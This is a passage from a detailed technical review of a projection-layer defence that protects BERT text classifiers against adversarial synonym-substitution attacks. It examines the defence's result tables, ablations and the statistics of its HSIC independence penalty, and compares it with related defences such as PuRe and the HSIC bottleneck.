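| IMDB | 92.1 | 92.3 | 5.3 / 71.0 / 78.6 | 4.0 / 69.9 / 78.6 | 15.0 / 71.9 / 83.5 |
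| AG News | 94.7 | 93.8 | 14.7 / 36.0 / 49.3 | 4.1 / 21.8 / 38.6 | 40.0 / 56.4 / 60.1 |
| SST-2 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 6.1 / 29.4 / 46.3 | 3.8 / 23.9 / 36.5 | 28.7 / 49.7 / 54.5 |
| QNLI | 91.6 | 91.4 | 4.7 / 17.0 / 33.5 | – | 10.5 / 25.9 / 43.1 |
| MNLI | 84.4 | 84.2 | 7.7 / 18.4 / 21.6 | – | 4.3 / 22.6 / 33.5 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 91.6 | 24.8 / 47.2 / 34.1 | – | 27.8 / 46.0 / 35.3 |

The layer did best in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Its largest lead was about 17 percentage points, on QNLI and SST-2. Even so, classifiers with the layer misclassified at least half of the SST-2 sentences and about two-thirds of the QNLI pairs under the TextFooler attack.

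QQP is the clear exception, where RobustT beat the layer by 13.1 points under TextFooler and 10.7 under TextBugger, and InfoBERT was also slightly ahead. Zheng and colleagues do not explain why. Text pairs do not seem to be a problem for the layer in general, because on QNLI, which also uses them, its accuracy under TextFooler was twice that of the best competing method.

The layer reduces clean accuracy slightly. The drop is largest on AG News, where the layer's 93.8% was the lowest of all the models, and PGD and FreeLB both reached 95.0%. On the full test set of 7,600 articles, that 1.2-point difference would mean about 90 more errors. On SST-2, the layer was 0.8 points below ordinary fine-tuning, or about seven sentences out of 872.

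Zheng and colleagues also report that attacks on the layer needed more queries. On IMDB, TextFooler averaged 2,674 queries per review, compared with 702 against the fine-tuned model. Much of this increase is probably due to the higher accuracy under attack, because a failed attack has to try replacing every word it can.

### How reliable the comparison is

Zheng and colleagues do not state how many texts they attacked, whether they averaged several training runs, or what values they chose for λ and the perturbation budget. In an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) introduced RobustT and attacked 872 texts from SST-2, 500 from IMDB and 1,000 from each of the other datasets. If they used similar sample sizes here, the difference between two defences has a standard error of roughly two to three percentage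 points. The layer's smallest leads, 3.2 points on MNLI under TextFooler and 3.7 on AG News under TextBugger, could therefore be due to chance, but most of the others are too large for that.

A bigger concern is that researchers train the competing defences differently. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) retested several of these defences with BERT on SST-2. The table compares accuracy under TextFooler as reported in the 2022, 2024 and 2025 papers.

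| Model | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 5.0% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| PGD | – | 18.1% | 12.6% |
| FreeLB | 14.4% | 29.4% | 10.8% |
| InfoBERT | 18.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| RobustT | 26.7% | 28.6% | – |

The papers report similar accuracy for the undefended model, but their figures for FreeLB range from 10.8% to 29.4%. This 18.6-point difference is slightly larger than the layer's 16.9-point lead over FreeLB. The choice of test sentences probably explains little of it, since the undefended results are so similar. Training settings are a more plausible cause. In one experiment by Zheng, Bao and colleagues, training a partly reinitialised BERT for ten epochs (passes through the training data) instead of three raised accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 15.7% to 27.5%.

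On SST-2, this uncertainty does not seem to have favoured the layer, because the 2024 paper compares the layer with the highest of the three FreeLB results. RobustT's accuracy on IMDB also rose from 55.6% in 2022 to 71.0% in 2024, so the layer was compared with a stronger baseline.

On the text-pair datasets QNLI, MNLI and QQP, the results for fine-tuning, FreeLB, InfoBERT and RobustT are identical in the 2022 and 2024 papers, so Zheng and colleagues presumably reused them. FreeLB did much better on all three single-text datasets in 2024 than in 2022, and it might have done better on the pairs too if retrained. The layer's large lead on QNLI is therefore less certain than its lead on SST-2. Its worse result on QQP is harder to dismiss, since the better result came from the older experiments.

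### Which parts of the method matter

Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the method and repeated the TextFooler attack. The table shows accuracy under attack, with ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

| Dataset | Full method | Without the layer | Without adversarial training | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 78.6% | 34.7% | 45.5% | 5.3% |
| AG News | 49.3% | 33.2% | 41.0% | 14.7% |
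| SST-2 | 43.6% | 29.4% | 36.4% | 6.1% |

The results without the layer are identical to the FreeLB results in the main comparison, including clean accuracy. Zheng and colleagues evidently treated FreeLB as their method with the layer removed, which suggests that the full method also uses FreeLB for adversarial training. Removing the layer also removes the reconstruction loss and the independence penalty, since both need it. The test therefore measures the combined effect of all three, and the effect of the bottleneck by itself remains unknown.

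The layer without adversarial training did better than adversarial training without the layer on all three datasets, which is the best evidence that the layer helps on its own. The concern about how well Zheng and colleagues trained FreeLB also matters less here, because the natural comparison for a model that sees no adversarial examples is fine-tuning, and fine-tuning results vary little between papers. On SST-2, the layer alone raised accuracy under TextFooler from about 6% to 36%. Combining the layer with adversarial training worked even better, especially on IMDB.

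The full method's accuracy under attack on SST-2 is 43.6% here but 46.3% in the main results, with the same clean accuracy of 91.3%. Someone may have swapped two digits. Either figure is well above that of every competing defence.

Another inconsistency is harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues compared four versions of the projector on SST-2, with one or two layers and with or without a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. These are the accuracies under attack for different values of r:

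| Projector | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 7 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, linear | 23.0% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 19.9% |
| One layer with ReLU | 12.6% | 23.5% | 23.9% | 17.1% |
| Two layers, linear | 26.4% | 31.1% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Two layers with ReLU | 17.1% | 27.7% | 24.5% | 18.4% |

The paper's method uses the two-layer linear version, yet this version reaches at most 31.1%, about 15 points below the main result. These models may have been trained without part of the objective, but the paper does not say so. At 31.1%, the layer would be less than two points ahead of FreeLB.

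In this table, adding a ReLU lowered accuracy under attack in seven of the eight cases. Zheng and colleagues argue that the ReLU destroys the linear structure of the subspace, so that even a low-dimensional subspace may contain perturbations. A simpler possible explanation, if the ReLU acts on the r compressed numbers, is that it would set every negative value to zero. Because r is small, losing those values would make it hard to represent clean features. Uddin and colleagues found that a non-linear autoencoder did far better than a linear projector on radio data, so the result probably reflects this particular design rather than non-linear projections in general.

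Two linear layers outperform one by 3 to 9 points. Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to a single linear map, so for the same r the extra layer does not let the model represent anything new. The difference must come from how training proceeds, the losses applied to each version, or chance.

In a separate test of the dimension r, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both peaked when r was between five and ten. Accuracy under attack stayed high at low dimensions and fell once r passed a threshold. Zheng and colleagues explain that a large subspace discards too little of the perturbation. This fits the role of the reconstruction loss, which hardly restricts M or the extractor when r is large, because the layer can then reconstruct clean features while passing on almost everything.

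Accuracy under attack also rose in fewer epochs than with PGD or FreeLB on SST-2 and AG News. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the low-dimensional structure of clean features, which they consider easier to learn than resistance to adversarial examples. They don't report training times, and fewer epochs do not necessarily mean less computing time. On another dataset, Wang and colleagues found that training with FreeLB took 2.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. If the layer is trained with FreeLB, each epoch should take at least as long as an epoch of FreeLB alone.

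### What the attacks test

The three attacks query the defended model as they search, so the results are more informative than those from a test on adversarial texts prepared against ordinary BERT.

The attacks follow fixed rules that their designers wrote without this defence in mind. TextFooler, for example, takes its synonyms from a fixed set of word vectors and never revises an earlier choice. In the setup of Jin and colleagues, a synonym must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word. None of the attacks searches for words that strongly affect the r numbers inside the layer.

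A search can fail to find an adversarial text even when one exists. Suppose a sentence has ten replaceable words with five acceptable synonyms each. The sentence then has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible versions, and a search that goes through the words once tries about 50 of them. Certified defences for text set a much stricter standard. *S-GBT* (2026) defines robustness as keeping the same prediction for every combination of allowed synonyms. Zheng and colleagues' accuracies do not measure how many texts would meet this standard.

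A text classifier can also look robust because it is badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match its accuracy. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that this can interfere with an attack's search for adversarial examples. For example, if deleting a word reduces the score gap between two classes from 30 to 20, the word clearly matters. But the model's confidence is within a few billionths of 100% both times, and single-precision arithmetic rounds both values to exactly 1. An attack that sees only these confidences cannot tell that the word is important.

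Raina and colleagues recommend temperature scaling to check whether apparent robustness is real. The tester divides all the scores by a constant before converting them to confidences, which leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes differences in confidence visible again. If an attack then succeeds much more often, the apparent robustness was an illusion. Zheng and colleagues report neither this test nor the calibration of their models. The layer and its extra losses could change the size of the scores, so some of the improvement might come from making the attack's search less effective.

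### Related work since 2024

Zheng and colleagues presented the layer in May 2024 at LREC-COLING, a computational linguistics conference. No replication, public code or direct extension seems to have appeared by late 2026. Wang and colleagues did not include the layer among the nine other defences they compared with their own.

Their method, PuRe, also uses principal components but removes the leading one instead of keeping it. For each text, it builds a matrix of final-layer features with one row per token (a word or part of a word). It finds the matrix's top singular direction and subtracts each token's component along that direction. It then combines the tokens into a single vector using an attention step with no trainable parameters. Wang and colleagues fine-tune BERT with these operations in place, without adversarial examples.

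On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. Zheng and colleagues' layer reached 36.4% without adversarial training, but the two experiments used different training settings and possibly different test sentences, so these results do not show which method is better.

PuRe's success is compatible with keeping the leading directions, because PuRe and the projection layer compute them from different data. The layer identifies directions along which whole texts differ from one another, while PuRe removes the direction that dominates among the tokens of a single text. Wang and colleagues associate that dominant direction with very common words.

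Removing the component accounts for only part of PuRe's improvement. Removal alone raised accuracy under TextFooler to 10.3%, and the attention step alone raised it to 16.1%. The complete method was less accurate, at 24.5%, when it computed the component with an exact SVD instead of a faster randomised one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes effective attacks harder to construct. If so, an attacker might undo some of that benefit by repeating each query and averaging the results.

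PuRe worked much less well on Qwen2.5, a more recent generative language model. Removing the leading component raised accuracy on SST-2 under the TextFooler attack from 5.7% to only 9.1%, and removing the first three raised it to 13.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that perturbations spread over more components in such models. Zheng and colleagues tested their layer only on BERT-base, so it is unclear whether five to ten dimensions would be enough for a newer model.

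## Making the kept and discarded features independent

Zheng and colleagues train their layer to reconstruct clean features, so it also keeps variation that the task does not need and that an attacker could exploit. They penalise dependence between the kept and discarded features to remove residual perturbations.

The penalty is meant to make the trained layer's kept and discarded features independent. The idea comes from PCA, on the reasoning that its kept and discarded features are independent because they are perpendicular. This does not follow, because perpendicular features can depend on each other completely.

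### Perpendicular, uncorrelated and independent

Perpendicularity is a property of each input, while correlation and independence describe how two quantities vary across many inputs. If two features always have equal values, projecting onto the first feature's axis keeps that feature and discards the other. The kept and discarded parts are then perpendicular for every input but perfectly correlated across inputs.

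PCA does avoid correlation on the data used to fit it. If S is the covariance matrix of those data and $\Lambda_p$ holds the variances along the kept directions, the covariance between the kept coordinates and the discarded part is

$$V_p^\top S\,(I-P) = \Lambda_p V_p^\top (I - V_pV_p^\top) = 0 .$$

On other data, including attacked inputs, S may be different and the covariance need not be zero.

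Zero covariance also rules out only a linear relationship. Let u take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let v = u². Both u and uv = u³ have a mean of zero, so the covariance of u and v is zero, even though u determines v completely. With p = 1, PCA would keep u and discard v, because u has a variance of 2/3 and v only 2/9.

If the features are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence. This also holds in other special cases, such as two variables that take only two values each, although *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) describes the Gaussian as the only family of distributions for which it does. A trained classifier's features are unlikely to be Gaussian, since they tend to form a cluster for each class. Suppose the kept coordinate separates positive from negative reviews, and the discarded coordinate averages zero in both classes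 but varies ten times as widely among positive reviews. The two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because a large discarded value almost certainly comes from a positive review.

### How HSIC measures dependence

Zheng and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*. It checks whether inputs that are similar in u also tend to be similar in v. A kernel k(u, u′) scores the similarity of two values of u, and a second kernel l(v, v′) does the same for v. If (u, v) and (u′, v′) come from two inputs drawn independently, then

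$$\mathrm{HSIC}(u,v) = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')\,l(v,v')] + \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]\,\mathbb{E}[l(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{u,v}\big[\mathbb{E}_{u'}[k(u,u')]\,\mathbb{E}_{v'}[l(v,v')]\big].$$

When u and v are independent, the three expectations are equal products and the total is zero.

Every kernel is an inner product of transformed values, k(u, u′) = φ(u)ᵀφ(u′), so HSIC is also the sum of the squared covariances between every transformed coordinate of u and every transformed coordinate of v. The linear kernel k(u, u′) = uᵀu′ leaves the values unchanged, so HSIC is the sum of the ordinary squared covariances, which is zero for u and u². The Gaussian kernel implicitly uses infinitely many non-linear functions of each variable, so it can detect that v is a function of u even though the two are uncorrelated.

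For the example, take the Gaussian kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2) for both variables. Values that differ by 1 have a similarity of 0.607, and values that differ by 2 have a similarity of 0.135. With the three cases u = −1, 0, 1 in order, so that v = 1, 0, 1, the similarities are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.607 & 0.135 \\ 0.607 & 1 & 0.607 \\ 0.135 & 0.607 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.607 & 1 \\ 0.607 & 1 & 0.607 \\ 1 & 0.607 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

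Multiplying matching entries and averaging gives 0.5269 for the first expectation. The product of the two overall averages is 0.5223. Averaging each row of K and of L, multiplying the matching row averages and taking the mean gives 0.5177. So

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(u, u^2) = 0.5269 + 0.5223 - 2 \times 0.5177 \approx 0.0138 .$$

This number is hard to interpret without a scale. Dividing it by the square root of HSIC(u, u) × HSIC(v, v) gives a normalised value between 0 and 1, which is 0.26 here.

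HSIC is zero if and only if the variables are independent, provided the kernels are characteristic. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different averages of φ. Gaussian kernels are characteristic at any width. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, proved that, under some technical conditions, it is enough for each kernel to be characteristic for its own variable. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) extends this result to much more general spaces.

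A characteristic kernel on only one of the two variables is not enough to detect every dependence. Gretton gives the example of points spread evenly around a ring, where a linear kernel on one coordinate misses the dependence even if the other coordinate has a characteristic kernel. The same happens with u and u² if the linear kernel is on u, because positive and negative values of u cancel out for every value of u².

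In practice one estimates HSIC from a batch of n inputs. The simplest estimator is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KQLQ), \qquad Q = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where K and L hold the similarities between all pairs of inputs and Q subtracts row and column averages. It tends to be too high, partly because every input is perfectly similar to itself. Zheng and colleagues use an unbiased version, which sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and adjusts the weights:

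$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right].$$

The HSIC estimator needs at least four inputs and can be slightly negative. The paper's loss formula sums a separate HSIC value for each input, which cannot be literally right because dependence cannot be measured from a single text. The implementation presumably computes one value per batch.

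### Kernel width, batch size and cost

HSIC with any Gaussian kernel is guaranteed to detect every dependence, but only with unlimited data. With real batches, the kernel's width σ in exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2σ²)) strongly affects how well HSIC detects dependence.

A very wide kernel makes HSIC behave like ordinary covariance. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, proves that the geometry of the transformed data approaches a scaled copy of the original data as the width grows. With the width σ measured in units of the median distance between data points, the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to (ρ/σ)², where ρ is the largest distance divided by the median. In the example, increasing the width from 1 to 10 reduces HSIC from 0.0138 to about 0.00000004. Part of this drop is a change of scale, but the normalised value also falls,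 from 0.26 to 0.0025.

A very narrow kernel fails in the opposite way, because it makes all inputs look equally dissimilar. If two BERT feature vectors differ by 0.5 in each of their 768 coordinates, the squared distance between them is 192, and a kernel of width 1 gives a similarity of e⁻⁹⁶, which is effectively zero. The penalty would then have almost no gradient.

The usual compromise is to set the width to the median distance between data points, as Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues did in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, call this a reasonable first guess, but point out that for some problems no Gaussian kernel works well. In an extreme example, they replace the fifteenth decimal place of one random number with that of another. The two numbers are then dependent, but detecting this with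 a distance-based kernel would take an impractically large number of samples.

Even at a sensible kernel width, HSIC depends on the scale of the features. Shrinking v to a tenth of its size leaves it completely determined by u, but reduces HSIC by a factor of 79. A network can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking the discarded features without making them any more independent, and the reconstruction loss already pushes it to do that. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) and *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) guard against this by normalising HSIC with the same square root as above. *Rectified LpJEPA* uses the result to look for dependence that the covariance matrix misses. Zheng and colleagues do not normalise HSIC in their formula, and they do not report the kernel width or whether it adapts as the features change.

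The batch size affects how much of the estimate is noise. According to Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, the simple estimator gives independent variables an average score of roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]\right)\left(1 - \mathbb{E}[l(v,v')]\right).$$

For independent variables distributed like u and v in the example, this error is 0.002 in a batch of 32. With kernels so narrow that all inputs look dissimilar, it rises to 0.031, more than twice the true value for the dependent pair. The unbiased estimator removes the error on average, though its estimates still vary from batch to batch.

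Dependence is harder to detect in high dimensions. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues tested HSIC on vectors that were dependent but uncorrelated. It generally detected strong dependence well, but not with 128 samples of two-dimensional vectors. Xu and colleagues started with a visibly dependent pair of variables and added independent noise dimensions. With the median kernel width, the test was reliable at four dimensions but not at ten or fifteen.

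BERT's discarded features can vary in more than 750 dimensions, and developers often fine-tune BERT with only 16 or 32 texts per batch. A penalty has an advantage over a single test because training averages its gradient over thousands of batches. But dependence involving only a few of those dimensions would contribute little to each distance, so the penalty may barely respond to it.

HSIC takes little computation compared with the rest of training. The number of operations grows with the square of the batch size and linearly with the number of features, as Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*. For 32 texts and 768 features, each similarity matrix takes about 0.8 million multiplications, whereas BERT needs tens of millions for every token. A batch of 128, the size Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022) used with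 an HSIC penalty in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, would need only 16 times as many. Zheng and colleagues compare just two vectors, the kept one and the discarded one. Comparing every pair of individual features would take far more computation, since 768 features form 294,528 pairs.

### What the penalty can and cannot separate

The argument for the penalty is easiest to see with one kept and one discarded coordinate. Let c be the class signal and t the strength of an attack, which varies from text to text independently of c. If the attack affects both coordinates, then

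$$\text{kept} = c + \alpha t, \qquad \text{discarded} = \beta t ,$$

and their covariance is αβ times the variance of t. It is zero only if α or β is zero. A perturbation that is split between the two parts makes them dependent, so a penalty on dependence pushes it to one side.

This works only if the batch contains attacked texts. In Zheng and colleagues' formulas, the adversarial loss uses the attacked input x′, but the penalty uses the clean input x. On clean inputs t is always zero, so the penalty does not depend on how the perturbation is split. The penalty could still help indirectly, for instance if attacks exploit the same directions in which clean texts vary.

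Computing the penalty on attacked inputs would create a different problem, because an attack depends on the class. It pushes positive reviews towards the negative side and negative reviews towards the positive side. Suppose the layer separates the class signal from the perturbation perfectly. The kept coordinate is then +1 or −1 according to the class, and the discarded coordinate contains the whole perturbation, −1 for the positive class and +1 for the negative. Each coordinate determines the other, so the penalty would be high despite the ideal separation. HSIC with the kernel of width 1 is 0.187, over 13 times its value for u and u².

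Even when the attack's strength is independent of the class, HSIC does not indicate which part should contain the perturbation, since swapping the kept and discarded features leaves it unchanged. Three very different arrangements all score zero:

| Kept features | Discarded features | HSIC | Loss that could rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class signal | Perturbation | 0 | None |
| Perturbation | Class signal | 0 | Classification and reconstruction losses |
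| Class signal and perturbation | Nothing | 0 | Adversarial loss |

A discarded part that is always zero is independent of everything and gives a perfect reconstruction. Once the extractor produces clean features that fit into the r kept dimensions, the penalty is zero on clean inputs and has no further effect. Whether attacked features lose their perturbation then depends on the adversarial loss and on where the attack moves them.

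*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also splits a network's features into two parts and classifies from only one, but it uses HSIC to treat the two parts differently. Its loss penalises dependence between the input and the kept features, which discourages the network from keeping details it does not need. It also penalises dependence between the label and the discarded features, so that the class signal has to go into the kept part. Used alone, the penalty on input dependence would throw away useful information, as Wang, Jian and colleagues point out, but the classification loss counteracts this.

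Statistical independence is also a property of a distribution, whereas an attacker chooses individual inputs. Suppose the kept and discarded features are independent across clean texts, and the classification head outputs "positive" when the kept coordinate is above zero. An attacker can still change the output by finding synonyms that move that coordinate from 1 to −1. The features' independence on clean texts does not make such synonyms harder to find.

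The theory of Miklautz and colleagues has a similar limit. For small perturbations, they bound the average change in the network's output by a constant times the HSIC between the input and the kept features. The average is over inputs drawn from a truncated Gaussian distribution. It can be small even if the output changes a great deal for a few inputs, so the bound is not a certificate for any particular input.

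### The results without the penalty

Despite these objections, the penalty made a large difference in experiments by Zheng and colleagues, who trained the model without it and repeated the TextFooler attack. The first three numeric columns show accuracy under attack, and the last two show accuracy on clean texts.

| Dataset | Full method | Without the penalty | Without the layer | Clean, full method | Clean, without the penalty |
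|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 78.6% | 41.3% | 34.7% | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| AG News | 49.3% | 37.3% | 33.2% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| SST-2 | 43.6% | 26.5% | 29.4% | 91.3% | 92.3% |

The figures seem to contradict Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that most of the improvement comes from the projector. Removing the projector also removes the penalty, and removing the penalty alone accounts for 85% of the resulting drop on IMDB and 75% on AG News. On SST-2, the model with the projector but without the penalty did slightly worse than the model without either. Removing the penalty was also more harmful than removing adversarial training on all three datasets.

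Zheng and colleagues probably compared the projector designs without the penalty, which may also explain the low figures in that comparison. Their own two-layer linear design reached only 26.4% to 31.1% there, and the method reaches 26.5% on SST-2 without the penalty. Clean accuracy is consistent with this, at 92.0% to 92.2% in the comparison and 92.3% without the penalty, but 91.3% for the full method.

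The drops of 12 to 37 percentage points are too large to result from the choice of test texts, but they could partly reflect variation between training runs. Zheng and colleagues also do not report whether they retuned the other settings after removing the penalty. If they kept a learning rate and number of epochs chosen for the full method, the version without the penalty would be at a disadvantage.

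The ablation shows that adding the penalty improved accuracy under attack, but not that independence was the reason. Zheng and colleagues do not report HSIC for the models trained with and without the penalty, or how much of the perturbation the layer kept. The penalty may have worked by shrinking features or by changing the size of the head's scores, which can mislead attacks that rely on confidence. It may also have moved class information from the discarded part into the kept part, which would increase the correct class's margin without removing any perturbation.

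Measuring HSIC after training can show that a defence designed to reduce it works for some other reason. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied defences against attackers who reconstruct the faces in a network's training data. One of them, BiDO, penalises HSIC between the images and the network's internal features. An external classifier recognised 88.2% of the faces reconstructed from an undefended network and 78.0% of those from a network trained with BiDO. However, BiDO did not lower HSIC, which was between 71.7 and 72.7 at four layers of the undefended network and between 73.6 and 73.7 with BiDO.

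Torp and colleagues then changed the weight of the penalty until HSIC did fall, to below 10 at three of the four layers. The defence became slightly worse, with 81.5% of the faces recognised. They also found that defences of this kind made networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. BiDO's penalty compares different quantities from Zheng and colleagues' penalty, so these results do not apply directly to theirs. But the results show that an HSIC penalty can change a network's behaviour without reducing HSIC.

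Experiments by Miklautz and colleagues, who tuned each version of their method separately, provide better evidence that HSIC penalties can improve robustness. They trained networks without adversarial examples to recognise four kinds of animal in COCO photographs, and attacked the whole image with ten-step PGD at a budget of 2/255. Adding the two HSIC penalties to the classification loss raised accuracy under attack from 35.3% to 45.9%. Their full method also includes two losses that pull the kept features towards their class average and the discarded features towards the overall average. It reached 58.4%, compared with 44.1% without the HSIC penalties. These results support penalties that assign the label and the input to either the kept or the discarded features, which the penalty of Zheng and colleagues does not do.

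### Other measures of dependence

Mutual information is the best-known alternative to HSIC. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Like HSIC with a characteristic kernel, it is zero only when the variables are independent. It needs no kernel, and rescaling a variable does not change it. The table compares several measures on the example, before and after shrinking v to a tenth of its size. The last column shows which measures a network could lower just by shrinking its discarded features.

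| Measure | u and u² | u and u²/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0 | 0 |
| HSIC, width 1 | 0.0138 | 0.00017 |
| Normalised HSIC, width 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Squared distance covariance | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
| Mutual information | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |

Normalised HSIC stays exactly the same here because v has only two values. With more values and a fixed kernel width, it could change. Distance covariance, which Gretton notes is a special case of HSIC, compares distances between inputs instead of kernel similarities and has no width to choose.

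Mutual information is much harder to estimate from a batch of high-dimensional features. It can even be infinite, as it would be between u and v = u² if u took continuous values. This is a concern for a projection layer because the kept and discarded parts are both exact functions of the same text.

Modern estimators of mutual information train a second network to tell genuine pairs (u, v) from mismatched ones, and its success gives a lower bound on the mutual information. This bound is useful for showing that u and v are dependent, but minimising it may not make them independent, because the main network can lower the bound by making the pairs harder to tell apart while the dependence remains. Xu and colleagues show that HSIC is also closely tied to a lower bound on mutual information, so a small HSIC does not guarantee that u and v share little information either. However, HSIC does not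 require training a second network. In their experiments, HSIC tests with a trained kernel generally beat tests based on mutual information at detecting difficult kinds of dependence.

Zheng and colleagues cite the weaker results of InfoBERT as evidence that mutual information is hard to optimise in high dimensions. But InfoBERT compares features with the input, while their method compares kept features with discarded ones, so the two methods differ in more than the measure they use. A fair test would keep the projection layer and replace only the HSIC term with mutual information.

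The simplest option is plain decorrelation, which penalises the sum of squared covariances between the kept and discarded features. This is HSIC with linear kernels. It has no kernel width to choose, but it would miss the relationship between u and u². For a fixed PCA projector, the penalty would already be zero on the data used to fit it. It could still affect a trained layer, which need not behave like PCA.

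Decorrelation may also do more in a trained network than its formula guarantees. *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations* (2022) argues that penalties on variance and covariance can make features pairwise independent, not just uncorrelated. Zheng and colleagues did not try decorrelation. If their kernel was wide compared with the distances between features, however, their penalty was close to decorrelation, and little of the improvement would come from HSIC's ability to detect non-linear dependence.

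## Other ways to separate clean from perturbed features

Other defences separate features without using a clean subspace. In 2021, Wang, Jian and colleagues applied HSIC to every layer of an image classifier, without a projection layer, so that each layer keeps information about the label and loses other details of the input. Later ones sort individual features into helpful and harmful ones, and some try to repair the harmful features instead of discarding them.

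### The HSIC bottleneck

Write X for the input, Y for the label and $Z_j$ for the output of layer j. The HSIC bottleneck adds two terms per layer to the usual training loss L, with positive weights α and β:

$$L + \sum_j \big[\,\alpha\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_j, X) - \beta\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_j, Y)\,\big].$$

The α term penalises each layer's dependence on the input, and the β term rewards its dependence on the label. An attack changes the input, so a layer that depends less on the input should respond less to the attack. The method produces no separate vector of unwanted features, because the network learns not to compute them.

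Wang, Jian and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a network with a single output h(X). They assume that:

- The d input coordinates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.
- The whole network, and the part of it after a hidden layer Z, compute continuous and bounded functions.
- The kernels are universal, meaning that functions built from them can approximate any such function as closely as desired.

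Then, for every perturbation δ that changes no coordinate by more than r,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|h(X+\delta) - h(X)| \le C\, r\, d\; \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) + o(r).$$

The remainder o(r) is negligible for small r. C depends on σ, the bounds on the functions, and a term that grows slowly as r shrinks.

This bound, like the later one by Miklautz and colleagues, limits only an average. The average also uses the same δ for every input, whereas an attacker chooses a new δ for each image. The factor d is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and photographs are not normally distributed.

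A companion theorem shows that HSIC(X, Z) also limits how much the output varies across inputs. An accurate classifier has to give different outputs for different classes, so it cannot reduce HSIC(X, Z) to zero. The CIFAR-10 ablation illustrates this problem, using a ResNet-18 without adversarial training, tested against a 20-step PGD attack. The HSIC values are for the last hidden layer.

| Training loss | HSIC with input | HSIC with label | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
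|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| Classification and input penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.03% | 10.10% |
| Classification and label reward | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.50% | 1.90% |
| All three terms | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |

With the input penalty but no label reward, the network did no better than guessing among ten classes. With both, accuracy under attack quadrupled without reducing clean accuracy.

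However, the measured HSIC values do not fit the theorem well. The most robust network's last layer depended more on the input than the ordinary network's (6.07 against 3.45). The ratio of label dependence to input dependence was almost the same in both, at about 1.4. Earlier layers, which the penalty also covers, could explain the mismatch.

The attack may also have been too weak. The ordinary network kept 8.57% accuracy, whereas Su and colleagues reduced the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to zero with a ten-step attack at the same budget of 8/255. On MNIST, the full method reached only 8.33% accuracy under attack.

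Combining the bottleneck with adversarial training produced smaller but more dependable gains. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose from 43.42% to 44.46% under AutoAttack and from 84.71% to 85.73% on clean images. When TRADES replaced standard adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, going from 49.38% to 49.43%.

### Predictive features that an attacker can exploit

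The HSIC bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the label, but an attacker may be able to exploit some of that too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Each coordinate of h(x) is a feature in this sense, up to scaling. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

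$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 .$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

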